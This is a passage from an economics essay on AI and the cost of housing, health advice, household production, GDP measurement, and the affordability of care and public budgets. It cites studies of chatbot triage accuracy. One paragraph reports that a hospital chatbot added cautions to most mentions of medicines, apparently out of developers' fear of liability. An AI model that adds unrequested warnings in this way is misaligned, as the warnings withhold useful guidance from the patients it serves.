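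Earlier inventions such as power tools, ready-made roof trusses and plasterboard, which replaced slower plaster, saved labour. They didn't stop building costs from rising, though costs might have risen faster without them. FloorDaily's *Builders See Demographics, Technology Shaping Housing Demand* reports a survey in which 45 percent of builders expected greater use of modular and panelised construction to support housing demand. Given the record of earlier inventions, that expectation is weak evidence that costs will fall.

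Some of the largest savings may come from using existing methods more widely. Building a townhouse in San Francisco or New York costs nearly twice as much as building a single-family home in Houston or Dallas. Potter attributes part of New York's costs to strict crane rules and expensive liability insurance, which factory construction can't remove.

Cheaper construction might not make homes affordable where they cost the most. Potter and Syverson compared building costs and house prices across US cities over more than half a century and found no close overall link, according to a summary on the blog Conversable Economist. In expensive coastal cities, including New York and those in California, house prices rose much more than building costs could explain. The two rose more closely together in Atlanta, Chicago, Houston and several other cities, so cheaper construction would probably help buyers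 more there.

Factory production also does little for people who already own a home. Builders can't, for example, install a factory-made bathroom pod behind the existing walls of an old house. Renovation now makes up nearly half of US spending on residential construction, about twice its share in 1970.

### Robots on building sites

Robots that work on site avoid the cost of transporting parts of a house. Builders can already use specialised machines to print layouts on floors, drill holes in ceilings, tie reinforcing steel or lay blocks. Each machine does one task, and people usually still have to move it, supply it with materials and finish the corners.

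A machine that does a single task can't save much money. If it fully takes over a task that makes up 5 percent of a builder's labour costs, it lowers the price of the house by 1.5 percent, not counting the cost of the machine. If the other trades have to wait for it to finish, even that saving could disappear.

General-purpose robots could eventually do many of these tasks, but a building site is much less predictable than the car factories where Google DeepMind tested its humanoid. The floor may be unfinished, and a new wall may block an opening that was there the day before. A robot would be most useful on large projects with many identical rooms, such as hotels, and least useful for one-off repairs, such as replacing a rotten window frame.

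## When households use AI in place of a paid service

AI can save households money even if repair firms become no more productive. If a chatbot can identify a failed air conditioner capacitor from a photo and explain how to replace it, the household can buy the part and do the repair itself for much less than a firm would charge. This is household production, and people have used machines to bring work into the home for more than a century.

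### Laundries, concerts and the value of time

In a 1965 paper, the economist Gary Becker treated households as small producers that combine the things they buy with their own time. The full cost of meeting a need is then

full cost = money spent + hours used × value of an hour

Suppose a commercial laundry charges $20 a load, and dropping off and collecting the clothes takes 15 minutes. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, the full cost is $25. Washing by hand costs $1 for soap and takes four hours, for a full cost of $81. A washing machine at home costs $3 a load and takes an hour, for a full cost of $23. The machine gives a household that would never have washed by hand a reason to stop using the laundry.

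Only 8 percent of US families had a washing machine in 1920, according to econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014). Rodale's popular history *The hidden herstory of laundry* describes how households sent their washing to commercial laundries until they began washing at home again with their own machines. The machine saved these families money but added unpaid hours, mostly for women, though it saved a great deal of time for families who had washed by hand.

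The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny argued in *After Industrial Society?* (1978) that households were creating a "self-service economy" by buying washing machines, cars and televisions instead of laundry services, bus journeys and cinema tickets, and supplying the labour themselves. The Baumol effect encourages this shift. If all wages double and the laundry's costs are mostly pay, its price rises to about $40 and the full cost of using it to $50. The full cost of washing at home rises to only $43, because the machine costs no more than before.

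Recorded music required even less of the household. At modern wages, the players' work in the Beethoven quartet described earlier costs about $70, or less than a cent per listener if 10,000 people hear a recording. Some people still want to hear the quartet live. Like a recording, one chatbot system can serve millions of people, but its users have to do some of the work, as they do with a washing machine, and they can do it badly.

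### How many people ask chatbots about health

Health advice is the best-studied case. KFF (2026), a US health policy research group, found in its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* that 32 percent of adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, while 80 percent had sought such information from a health professional. About 16 percent had used AI to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem, the use most likely to replace a visit.

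About 230 million people worldwide discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). In China, the health app AQ had 30 million monthly users in January 2026 and answered more than 10 million questions a day, according to FutureCIO (2026).

Among AI users surveyed by KFF with household incomes below $40,000, about a third said a major reason they asked AI was that they couldn't afford a health care provider. Many of them might otherwise have had no advice, in which case the chatbot isn't replacing a paid service.

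### A model's accuracy and its users' accuracy

People using a chatbot can fail to reach the right answer even when the chatbot can produce it on its own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

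| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% of cases |
| Model talks to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant answers after talking to the model | under 34.5% |
| Participant answers without the model | over 40% |

The last figure comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In just under a third of the cases, the model never named a relevant condition, often because the participant had omitted symptoms. In roughly another third, the model named one, but the participant didn't include it in the final answer. This is unsurprising because only 34 percent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants had no good way to tell which.

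For a household, choosing the right action matters more than naming the medical condition. Participants who used a chatbot chose the right action in at most 44 percent of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone were right about the action in only 56 percent of cases.

These results probably understate what people can do with AI now, because the participants weren't ill and the models, including GPT-4o, are old. OpenAI said its current models are much better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But a better model doesn't help much if the user leaves out an important symptom.

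A chatbot can diagnose symptoms more accurately when it asks more questions. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the versions that interviewed the user were about 28 percent more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses also included the right one more often than lists by clinicians who read the same conversation. The clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot is more accurate than a clinician during a visit. The study also didn't test whether users made better decisions.

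The results of tests of whether a chatbot recognises an emergency depend heavily on how researchers ask. Ramaswamy and colleagues (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026) found that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that was too slow in 52 percent of emergencies, based on only four cases with 16 variants each. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) gave the basic versions of those cases to six other models. The error rate was 17 percent with the original multiple-choice format and 50 percent when the models answered patient-style messages in their own words. In every free-text error, the model told the patient to get care the same day, which counted as too slow.

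Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency*, a November 2026 study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was too slow in 4.7 percent of its answers, and in 8 percent of those about high-risk cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 22 percent of its answers about high-risk cases.

### Whether chatbots replace visits

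Most people who use chatbots for health questions seem to use them alongside doctors. In a late 2025 Gallup survey, Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found that 59 percent of recent users used AI for research before a visit and 56 percent after one. Barr (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a Google chatbot designed to help patients decide what to ask their doctor.

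But 14 percent of recent users in the Gallup survey said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past month. Raynes and Maese estimate that this amounts to 14 million adults. That looks too high, because only a quarter of US adults had ever used AI for health, and 14 percent of that quarter is about 9 million.

Chatbot advice also leads some people to seek care. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 25 percent of users had sought care because AI recommended it, while 22 percent had postponed a visit because AI reassured them. In a US survey by the insurance marketplace eHealth, 30 percent said the advice led them to get care and 37 percent said it led them not to, according to eMarketer's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care*. These answers don't establish the effect on total visits,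 because people who postpone a visit may still go later.

*Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, by Heumann and Steinhubl, compared US search and visit data from 2004 to 2019. According to Breda and colleagues' summary, more searches for a symptom predicted fewer visits for it. This suggests that people can replace some visits with information, but national trends don't show whether the people who searched were the ones who made fewer visits.

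The strongest evidence on chatbots comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They gave a randomly chosen half of participating doctors' patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. Patients with access kept their appointments about as often as the others. They were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription (from a baseline of 87 percent) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from a baseline of 23 percent). Total spending didn't change. Only 17 percent of patients with access used the chatbot, so the effects on actual users were probably much larger.

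The chatbot's advice followed the same pattern. It recommended tests without warning 94.5 percent of the time but added cautions to most mentions of medicines. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fear of lawsuits among developers, who could be liable for recommending the wrong drug but don't pay for unnecessary tests. A free chatbot can therefore move spending from one part of a hospital to another without reducing it.

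Patients with access were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, though this could be due to chance. The main gap in the evidence is that the experiment can't show how many people would never have booked an appointment, because everyone in it already had one.

### Repairs and tutoring

There is much less evidence on home repair and tutoring. Google's data on how people use its Gemini chatbot give a rough indication. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, report that people use Gemini heavily for education and for dealing with banks and public services, and little for cooking and housework, relative to the time they spend on each activity. Heavy use for education doesn't show that children learn as much as they would with a tutor.

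Households could save a lot on repairs. The air-conditioner repair in the previous section costs about $243, including $20 for the capacitor. If the household does the job in an hour and a half and values its time at $20 an hour, the full cost is $50. Even if it then has to call a technician half the time, the average cost is about $172. Trying first is worthwhile if it works more than about one time in five, though this calculation leaves out the risk of injury from a capacitor, which can hold a dangerous charge after the power is off.

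A household can usually tell whether an AI-guided repair has worked, for example by checking whether the air conditioner starts. It is much harder to tell whether a reassuring medical answer was right. Guided repair could therefore be a better use of AI than its small share of current use suggests.

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) use US browsing data to estimate that households that adopt ChatGPT spend more time on leisure sites and about as much as before on productive online tasks. Because households mostly use ChatGPT for productive tasks, Blank and colleagues infer that it makes them more efficient. This inference is plausible but indirect. The data leave out smartphones, as UCLA Anderson Review notes, so some of the extra leisure browsing could have moved from a phone to a computer.

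### Why these gains are missing from GDP

Suppose a parent would normally pay $100 for a consultation and spend two hours travelling and waiting, but instead gets an equally good answer from a free chatbot in 15 minutes.

| | Consultation | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 | $0 |
| Time, at $20 an hour | $40 | $5 |
| Full cost to the household | $140 | $5 |
| Counted in GDP | $100 | $0 |

The household is $135 better off. If the household saves the $100 and the clinic leaves the appointment empty, GDP falls by $100. If the household spends the $100 on restaurant meals instead, GDP recovers but includes only the meals, even though the household also has the AI's answer. The gain shows up in GDP only indirectly, for example if the clinic gives the appointment to someone who would otherwise have gone without.

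The clinic's productivity can also appear to fall. Suppose it charges $100 a visit and sees four patients with simple questions for half an hour each and six others for an hour each. It takes in $1,000 in eight hours, or $125 an hour. If the four patients with simple questions use chatbots instead and the clinic closes two hours earlier, it takes in $600 in six hours, or $100 an hour. Measured labour productivity falls by 20 percent, although nobody works more slowly.

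Coyle and colleagues argue that any innovation that moves work into the home can seem to reduce productivity, because official statistics cover paid work much better than unpaid work. Conversely, when more women took paid jobs in the 1970s and 1980s and some families began paying others to do their housework, measured productivity growth rose.

The potential for such errors is growing. Coyle and colleagues identify eight categories of paid work that households could partly do themselves, including child care, home health care and food services. These categories grew from about 11 percent of US nonfarm employment in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025.

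Adding household production to GDP wouldn't fully solve the problem. Statisticians can value it at what the same hours of work would cost on the market, but then saving time reduces measured output. If AI cuts a household's tax paperwork from four hours to one, the measured value of that work at $20 an hour falls from $80 to $20, although the tax return is the same. Better accounts would count completed tasks as well as hours.

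### What households can't do for themselves

Breda and colleagues cite older research suggesting that a patient's history alone provides the basis for 75 to 80 percent of diagnoses, and a chatbot can take that history in conversation. But it can't provide physical treatment, such as setting a broken wrist. It helps even less with child care, because a parent who stops using a nursery still has to look after the child during those hours and may lose wages as a result.

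In other cases, the law prevents households from replacing a paid service with AI. People can't prescribe themselves antibiotics, and in the US they generally need a certified technician to refill an air conditioner's refrigerant. A California law from 2025 also bars companies from implying that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed professional.

Rare errors can cancel the savings. Suppose one health question in 20 concerns an emergency, and the chatbot wrongly reassures the user in 8 percent of those cases. Then one answer in 250 is dangerous. If each chatbot answer otherwise saves the household $135, the gain disappears once the average dangerous answer does $33,750 of harm. That is less than three months of healthy life at $150,000 per year, the value used in the earlier estimates for US medicine. Doctors miss emergencies too, so the calculation should include only the chatbot's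 additional misses.

Doing the work at home also takes time and skill. Someone who has never opened an air conditioner might need five hours instead of one and a half, and a parent with two jobs may not have that long. In the Chinese experiment, younger and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot. Chen and colleagues found no change in how doctors treated patients without access, so people who didn't use the chatbot gained nothing from other patients' use of it.

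## Who can afford services that become relatively dearer

However much households do for themselves with AI, most will still need other people for nursing, child care and many repairs. Baumol argued in later work that people won't have to make do with less of these services, even if they keep getting more expensive relative to everything else. If productivity rises in most industries and falls in none, a society can produce more of everything, so it can afford more care as well as more goods.

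Suppose a country has an income of $100 per person and spends $17 of it on health care, roughly the US share. Income then doubles while the prices of other things stay the same, and health care's share rises to 35 percent. Health care now costs $70 per person, which leaves $130 for everything else, up from $83. People can buy 57 percent more of other things.

Baumol's argument is right about society as a whole. But each family pays for care from its own income, and a government pays from the taxes it can collect. Either source of money can fall behind while the economy grows.

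### People whose income falls behind

Suppose care prices and average pay both rise by 30 percent, and other prices don't change. A worker whose pay also rises by 30 percent works as long as before to pay for an hour of care, but one whose pay rises by only 5 percent must work about 24 percent longer, because 1.30 divided by 1.05 is about 1.24.

How much a relative price rise hurts a family depends on how much care it buys. In the US, child care takes about 33 percent of a typical single parent's income and 10 percent of a two-parent household's. The table shows what happens to each $100 of these households' original income.

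| Family | Spent on care | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Single parent, before | $33 | $67 |
| Single parent, income up 5% | $42.90 | $62.10 |
| Single parent, income up 30% | $42.90 | $87.10 |
| Couple, before | $10 | $90 |
| Couple, income up 5% | $13 | $92 |

With the same 5 percent rise in income, the couple has slightly more left after paying for care, while the single parent has 7 percent less. The single parent would need a rise of about 10 percent to stay level.

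Older pensioners can find care harder to afford even if wages rise for everyone. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that US Social Security sets new pensions in line with wages but afterwards raises them only in line with prices. If someone retires at 67 and care prices then rise 2 percent a year faster than prices in general, an hour of home care will take a 43 percent larger share of their pension by the time they are 85. The Baumol effect therefore gradually reduces how much care a pension can buy for the people most likely to need it.

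In the most extreme of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examine, GDP is 35 percent higher after three decades than it would have been without AI, but the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Because other workers' pay wouldn't be rising, carers' pay wouldn't have to rise to keep up. Care could still become more expensive if the richest fifth hired many more carers, and almost nobody else would then have extra income to pay for it.

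### What automation does to a government's budget

Where taxes pay for care, a worker with lagging pay doesn't face the higher price directly. The government does. Bastani and colleagues model whether automation makes this easier or harder, starting from the budget:

deficit = s_E − τ_L × s_L − τ_K × (1 − s_L) − τ_c × (1 − s_E) − other items

Every term is a share of value added, which is close to GDP. Spending on public services is s_E, labour's share of income is s_L, and capital receives the rest. The tax rates on labour income, capital income and private consumption are τ_L, τ_K and τ_c. The deficit excludes interest on existing debt.

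If tax rates and the other items stay the same, the deficit changes by

(1 + τ_c) × change in s_E − (τ_L − τ_K) × change in s_L

Automation can widen government deficits by raising spending, because the Baumol effect makes public services relatively more expensive. It can also weaken the tax base by moving income from workers to owners of capital, because European governments tax capital more lightly than labor.

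Bastani and colleagues fit the model to 2023 data for the 27 EU countries. Public services, including health care, education and social care, make up 18.3 percent of value added. Workers receive 51.9 percent of income. Taxes take 37.0 percent of labour income and 19.6 percent of capital income. In the main scenario, machines take over 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services.

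The result depends on how much the government then provides. It can provide the quantity households would choose if they had to pay the full cost, or it can keep providing the same quantity as before.

| Main scenario, EU-27 | Services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Effect of spending on the deficit, points of value added | +0.09 | −2.45 |
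| Effect of the tax base | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the deficit (rounded) | +0.87 | −1.54 |

When services follow demand, the deficit rises by nearly one percent of value added, even though the economy is 12 percent larger. Almost all of the increase comes from a change in the tax base. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and capital is taxed at a rate 17.4 points lower than labour. Tax receipts therefore grow more slowly than the economy, and fall by 0.79 percentage points as a share of value added.

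If public services stay fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of value added because the same schools and hospitals take up a smaller share of a larger economy. Private consumption grows by 17 percent, so voters would have to accept spending much more on everything else and no more on care. Between these extremes, public services could grow by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit. A weaker form of Baumol's argument therefore holds here. At existing tax rates, the EU could afford more public services, though fewer than people would want.

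### How far the European result can be trusted

The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 points because wages rise by only 2.8 percent in this scenario and the relative cost of public services by 1.5 percent, while capital income rises by 23 percent. If AI made private-sector workers more productive instead of replacing them, more of the gain would go to wages, the Baumol effect would be larger and the tax base would not shrink in the same way. With a 10 percent rise in the relative cost of public services, the formula gives an effect of about half a point. The finding that the tax base matters most therefore applies to automation that mainly benefits capital.

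Affordability also depends on how fast demand grows. Bastani and colleagues assume that people who become 10 percent richer want 10 percent more public services if relative costs don't change, but they acknowledge evidence that demand for health care rises faster than income. If public services' share of value added rose from 18.3 to just 19 percent, the extra spending would add about as much to the deficit as changes in the tax base do.

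Other assumptions change the size of the effect more than its direction:

| Assumption | Change in the deficit, services follow demand | Services held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Public services automate as fast as the private sector | +0.92 | −1.78 |
| The amount of capital can't grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all the added capital and pay tax on it at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
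| Foreigners own it but pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In the model, faster automation of public services doesn't help the budget when the government expands services to meet demand. Automation lowers their cost, but the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the government spends more to keep services growing with the economy. By contrast, AI that helps a teacher prepare lessons, without automating the teacher's work, lowers the deficit.

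Foreign ownership matters more for Europe, because companies outside the EU may own many of the AI systems that take over European workers' tasks. The profits then go abroad before residents can spend them, and European governments lose consumption tax as well as capital tax.

Slower growth in cash benefits could reverse the main result. These benefits come to 17.6 percent of value added and, in the model, grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices, their cost would fall by about 2.0 points of value added, more than enough to cover the 0.87 points. But the money for public services would then come from pensioners and other claimants, whose benefits would fall behind other people's incomes.

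Bastani and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations, and their model leaves out unemployment, which would worsen the budget. The most reliable conclusion is that growth doesn't automatically pay for public services if people expect those services to grow with the economy.

### Whether AI would help pay for US health care

For the US, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate in a Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual federal deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036. But effects specific to AI could undo more than half of that reduction. These include a shift from labour to capital income, as in the European model, along with fewer people in work, higher interest rates and more defence spending.

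AI could make health care cheaper, since administration accounts for a quarter of the cost of health programmes, according to Bove (2026) in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. But AI could also raise government spending by helping people live longer. In a highly disruptive scenario, there would be 3 million more Americans of retirement age by 2036, all eligible for benefits. The deficit is a poor measure of whether the country is better off because it would count the cost of their benefits but not the value of their longer lives.

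The saving on administration is doubtful. Hospitals and insurers have so far used much of their AI against each other, and Medicare saves nothing from a clinic's lower costs until it revises its fees. An earlier Brookings paper, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), estimates that the federal deficit in 2044 could be 0.82 percent of GDP lower or 1.63 percent of GDP higher, depending on how AI affects death rates, the price of health care and the demand for it.

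Mark Warshawsky of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reaches a more pessimistic result. Debt Dispatch's *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Would Worsen the Fiscal Outlook, Without Health Care Reform* quotes him as finding that higher productivity "actually worsens the fiscal situation". One cause is the Baumol effect in health care, which does much more damage in his model than in the European one, probably because he assumes that an ageing population makes workers scarce. Some of that scarcity could ease if AI displaced many office workers.

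Dynan and colleagues show why official projections may be too hopeful. Using the Congressional Budget Office's methods, they estimate that an extra half percentage point of annual productivity growth in private business would lower federal debt after 30 years by 39 percentage points of GDP, from the 175 percent now projected. Of those 39 points, 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. This is close to the European case in which services stay fixed.

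Congress has not usually let that happen. Dynan and colleagues find that revenue, defence spending and most other spending outside the largest benefit programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades, so they think the projected improvement could be partly illusory. They also point out a political problem with Baumol's reply, which is that few voters support higher taxes even though median US income, adjusted for inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago. Voters may therefore refuse to pay for more care through taxes even if the country can afford it.

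### Taxing capital more

The simplest way to make up for a shrinking tax base is to raise taxes on capital income, which is growing. In the main European scenario, capital receives about 53 percent of income after automation. Raising the tax rate on capital income from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent would cover the 0.87-point deficit, if the higher rate didn't discourage investment.

That condition is doubtful, and the European model can't be used to test it because, in it, tax rates have no effect on investment. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving, investment and growth. Capital can also move abroad, so a country that acts alone would collect less revenue and lose more investment than if it acted with others.

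The potential revenue is still large. In the extreme US scenario, federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to about 126 percent after three decades, which is 49 percentage points below the official projection. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gain with owners of capital, so that the government could tax it at that group's average rate, debt would fall to about 81 percent, 94 points below the projection. A consumption tax that exempted moderate spending would also reach owners of capital. It would discourage investment less, but owners could delay paying it by saving their profits.

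A government could also use the revenue to lower taxes on work, which would directly make care cheaper. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15 percent. In the nursery example, where care costs $8 per child-hour, that would save up to 75 cents, or 9 percent. But these taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, which voters protect partly because workers feel they have earned the benefits.

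### Subsidising care

A subsidy can help people whose incomes rise more slowly than the economy grows. If the average US price of child care, $13,184 a year, rises by 30 percent while a parent's pay rises by 5 percent, a subsidy of about $3,300 a year would keep what the parent pays at the same share of income.

Limiting the subsidy to poorer families makes it cheaper, but parents then lose it as they earn more. Dynan and colleagues suggest that free or low-cost services for everyone, such as pre-school education or personal care for older people, might win more support and carry less stigma. But they would cost much more, because they would also cover many people who could have paid for the services themselves.

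The main economic objection to a subsidy is that it doesn't produce carers. If nurseries can easily hire more staff, a subsidy of $2 an hour lowers what parents pay from $8 to about $6. If the number of places can't grow, parents compete for the same places until the fee reaches $10, and they still pay $8 themselves. The subsidy may work better after some years, as higher fees attract more staff. In medicine, this could take a long time because doctors need a decade or more to train.

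### Raising low pay

Higher pay for the lowest earners would directly address the lag in their wages. *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker, 2026) argues that the US has done this before. Productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, and most workers shared in the gains. Baker credits unions, which then covered about a third of private-sector workers and now cover just over 6 percent, and a minimum wage that rose with productivity until 1968. If the minimum wage had kept rising with productivity, it would now be close to $28 an hour.

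Raising low wages would also make care more expensive, because many carers are low-paid. If the median US child care worker's pay rose from $16.82 to $28 an hour, an hour of care for one child in the nursery example would cost about $11.30 instead of $8. A parent whose own pay also rose from $16.82 to $28 would have to work about 15 percent less time than before to pay for that hour. A parent who already earned $30 and got no raise would have to work about 42 percent longer.

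Baker notes that unemployment was below 4 percent in 1968, despite three decades of rising minimum wages. That is weak evidence about the effects of a $28 minimum, which is more than the median US worker earns today. At that wage, many nurseries would probably lose customers and close unless a subsidy covered the added wage costs. A smaller increase carries less risk and could reduce the high staff turnover in child care.

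Baker also proposes a shorter working week. Parents who worked 32 hours instead of 40 would need up to a fifth less child care. But each carer would work a fifth less too, and a nursing home, which must stay open all week, would need more staff.

### Admitting more care workers

Immigration can increase the number of carers, which subsidies can't do. Suppose a town's nurseries expand their staff by 10 percent by hiring carers from abroad, and parents buy about 5 percent more care when its price falls by 10 percent. Fees would have to fall by about 17 percent to fill all the new places. Families whose pay has lagged would gain the most relative to their income, and some parents could return to work.

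The clearest argument against admitting care workers from abroad is that it could lower the pay of carers already in the country. Their pay would drop by about 28 percent if it absorbed the whole fall in fees, but the actual drop would be smaller because some carers would leave for other jobs. The argument for admitting care workers is strongest where nurseries have waiting lists and unfilled posts, because new arrivals could fill those posts without lowering anyone's pay. Recruiting abroad can also leave the workers' home countries short of staff, and carers whose visas tie them to one employer may be afraid to complain about bad treatment.

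Some of the extra carers could instead be people who lose their jobs to AI. Dynan and colleagues suggest publicly funded work caring for children and older people if jobs become permanently scarce, because some of this work needs little training or equipment. They expect many people to be unable to afford the elder care they want, so these jobs would add to private care more than replace it. But a former accountant may be unwilling or unsuited to bathe a frail stranger, and poor care can harm the people who receive it.

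### Letting private provision grow

A government can also let public services grow only as fast as existing taxes allow and leave households to buy the rest. In the main European scenario, households would have to pay for about 3.6 percent of the services they want, through private providers or user fees. That is a small share, and people whose incomes have risen could buy more care without waiting for voters to agree on a tax.

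The worker with the 5 percent pay rise would have to rely on the public service, and its quality could suffer. Private clinics and nurseries compete for the same nurses and carers, so they can raise the public sector's wage bill or lengthen its queues. Richer families who stop using the public service may also become less willing to pay taxes for it. User fees with exemptions for people on low incomes would avoid some of these problems, because everyone would still use the same service. But the fees would deter some people just above the exemption limit from seeking care they need.
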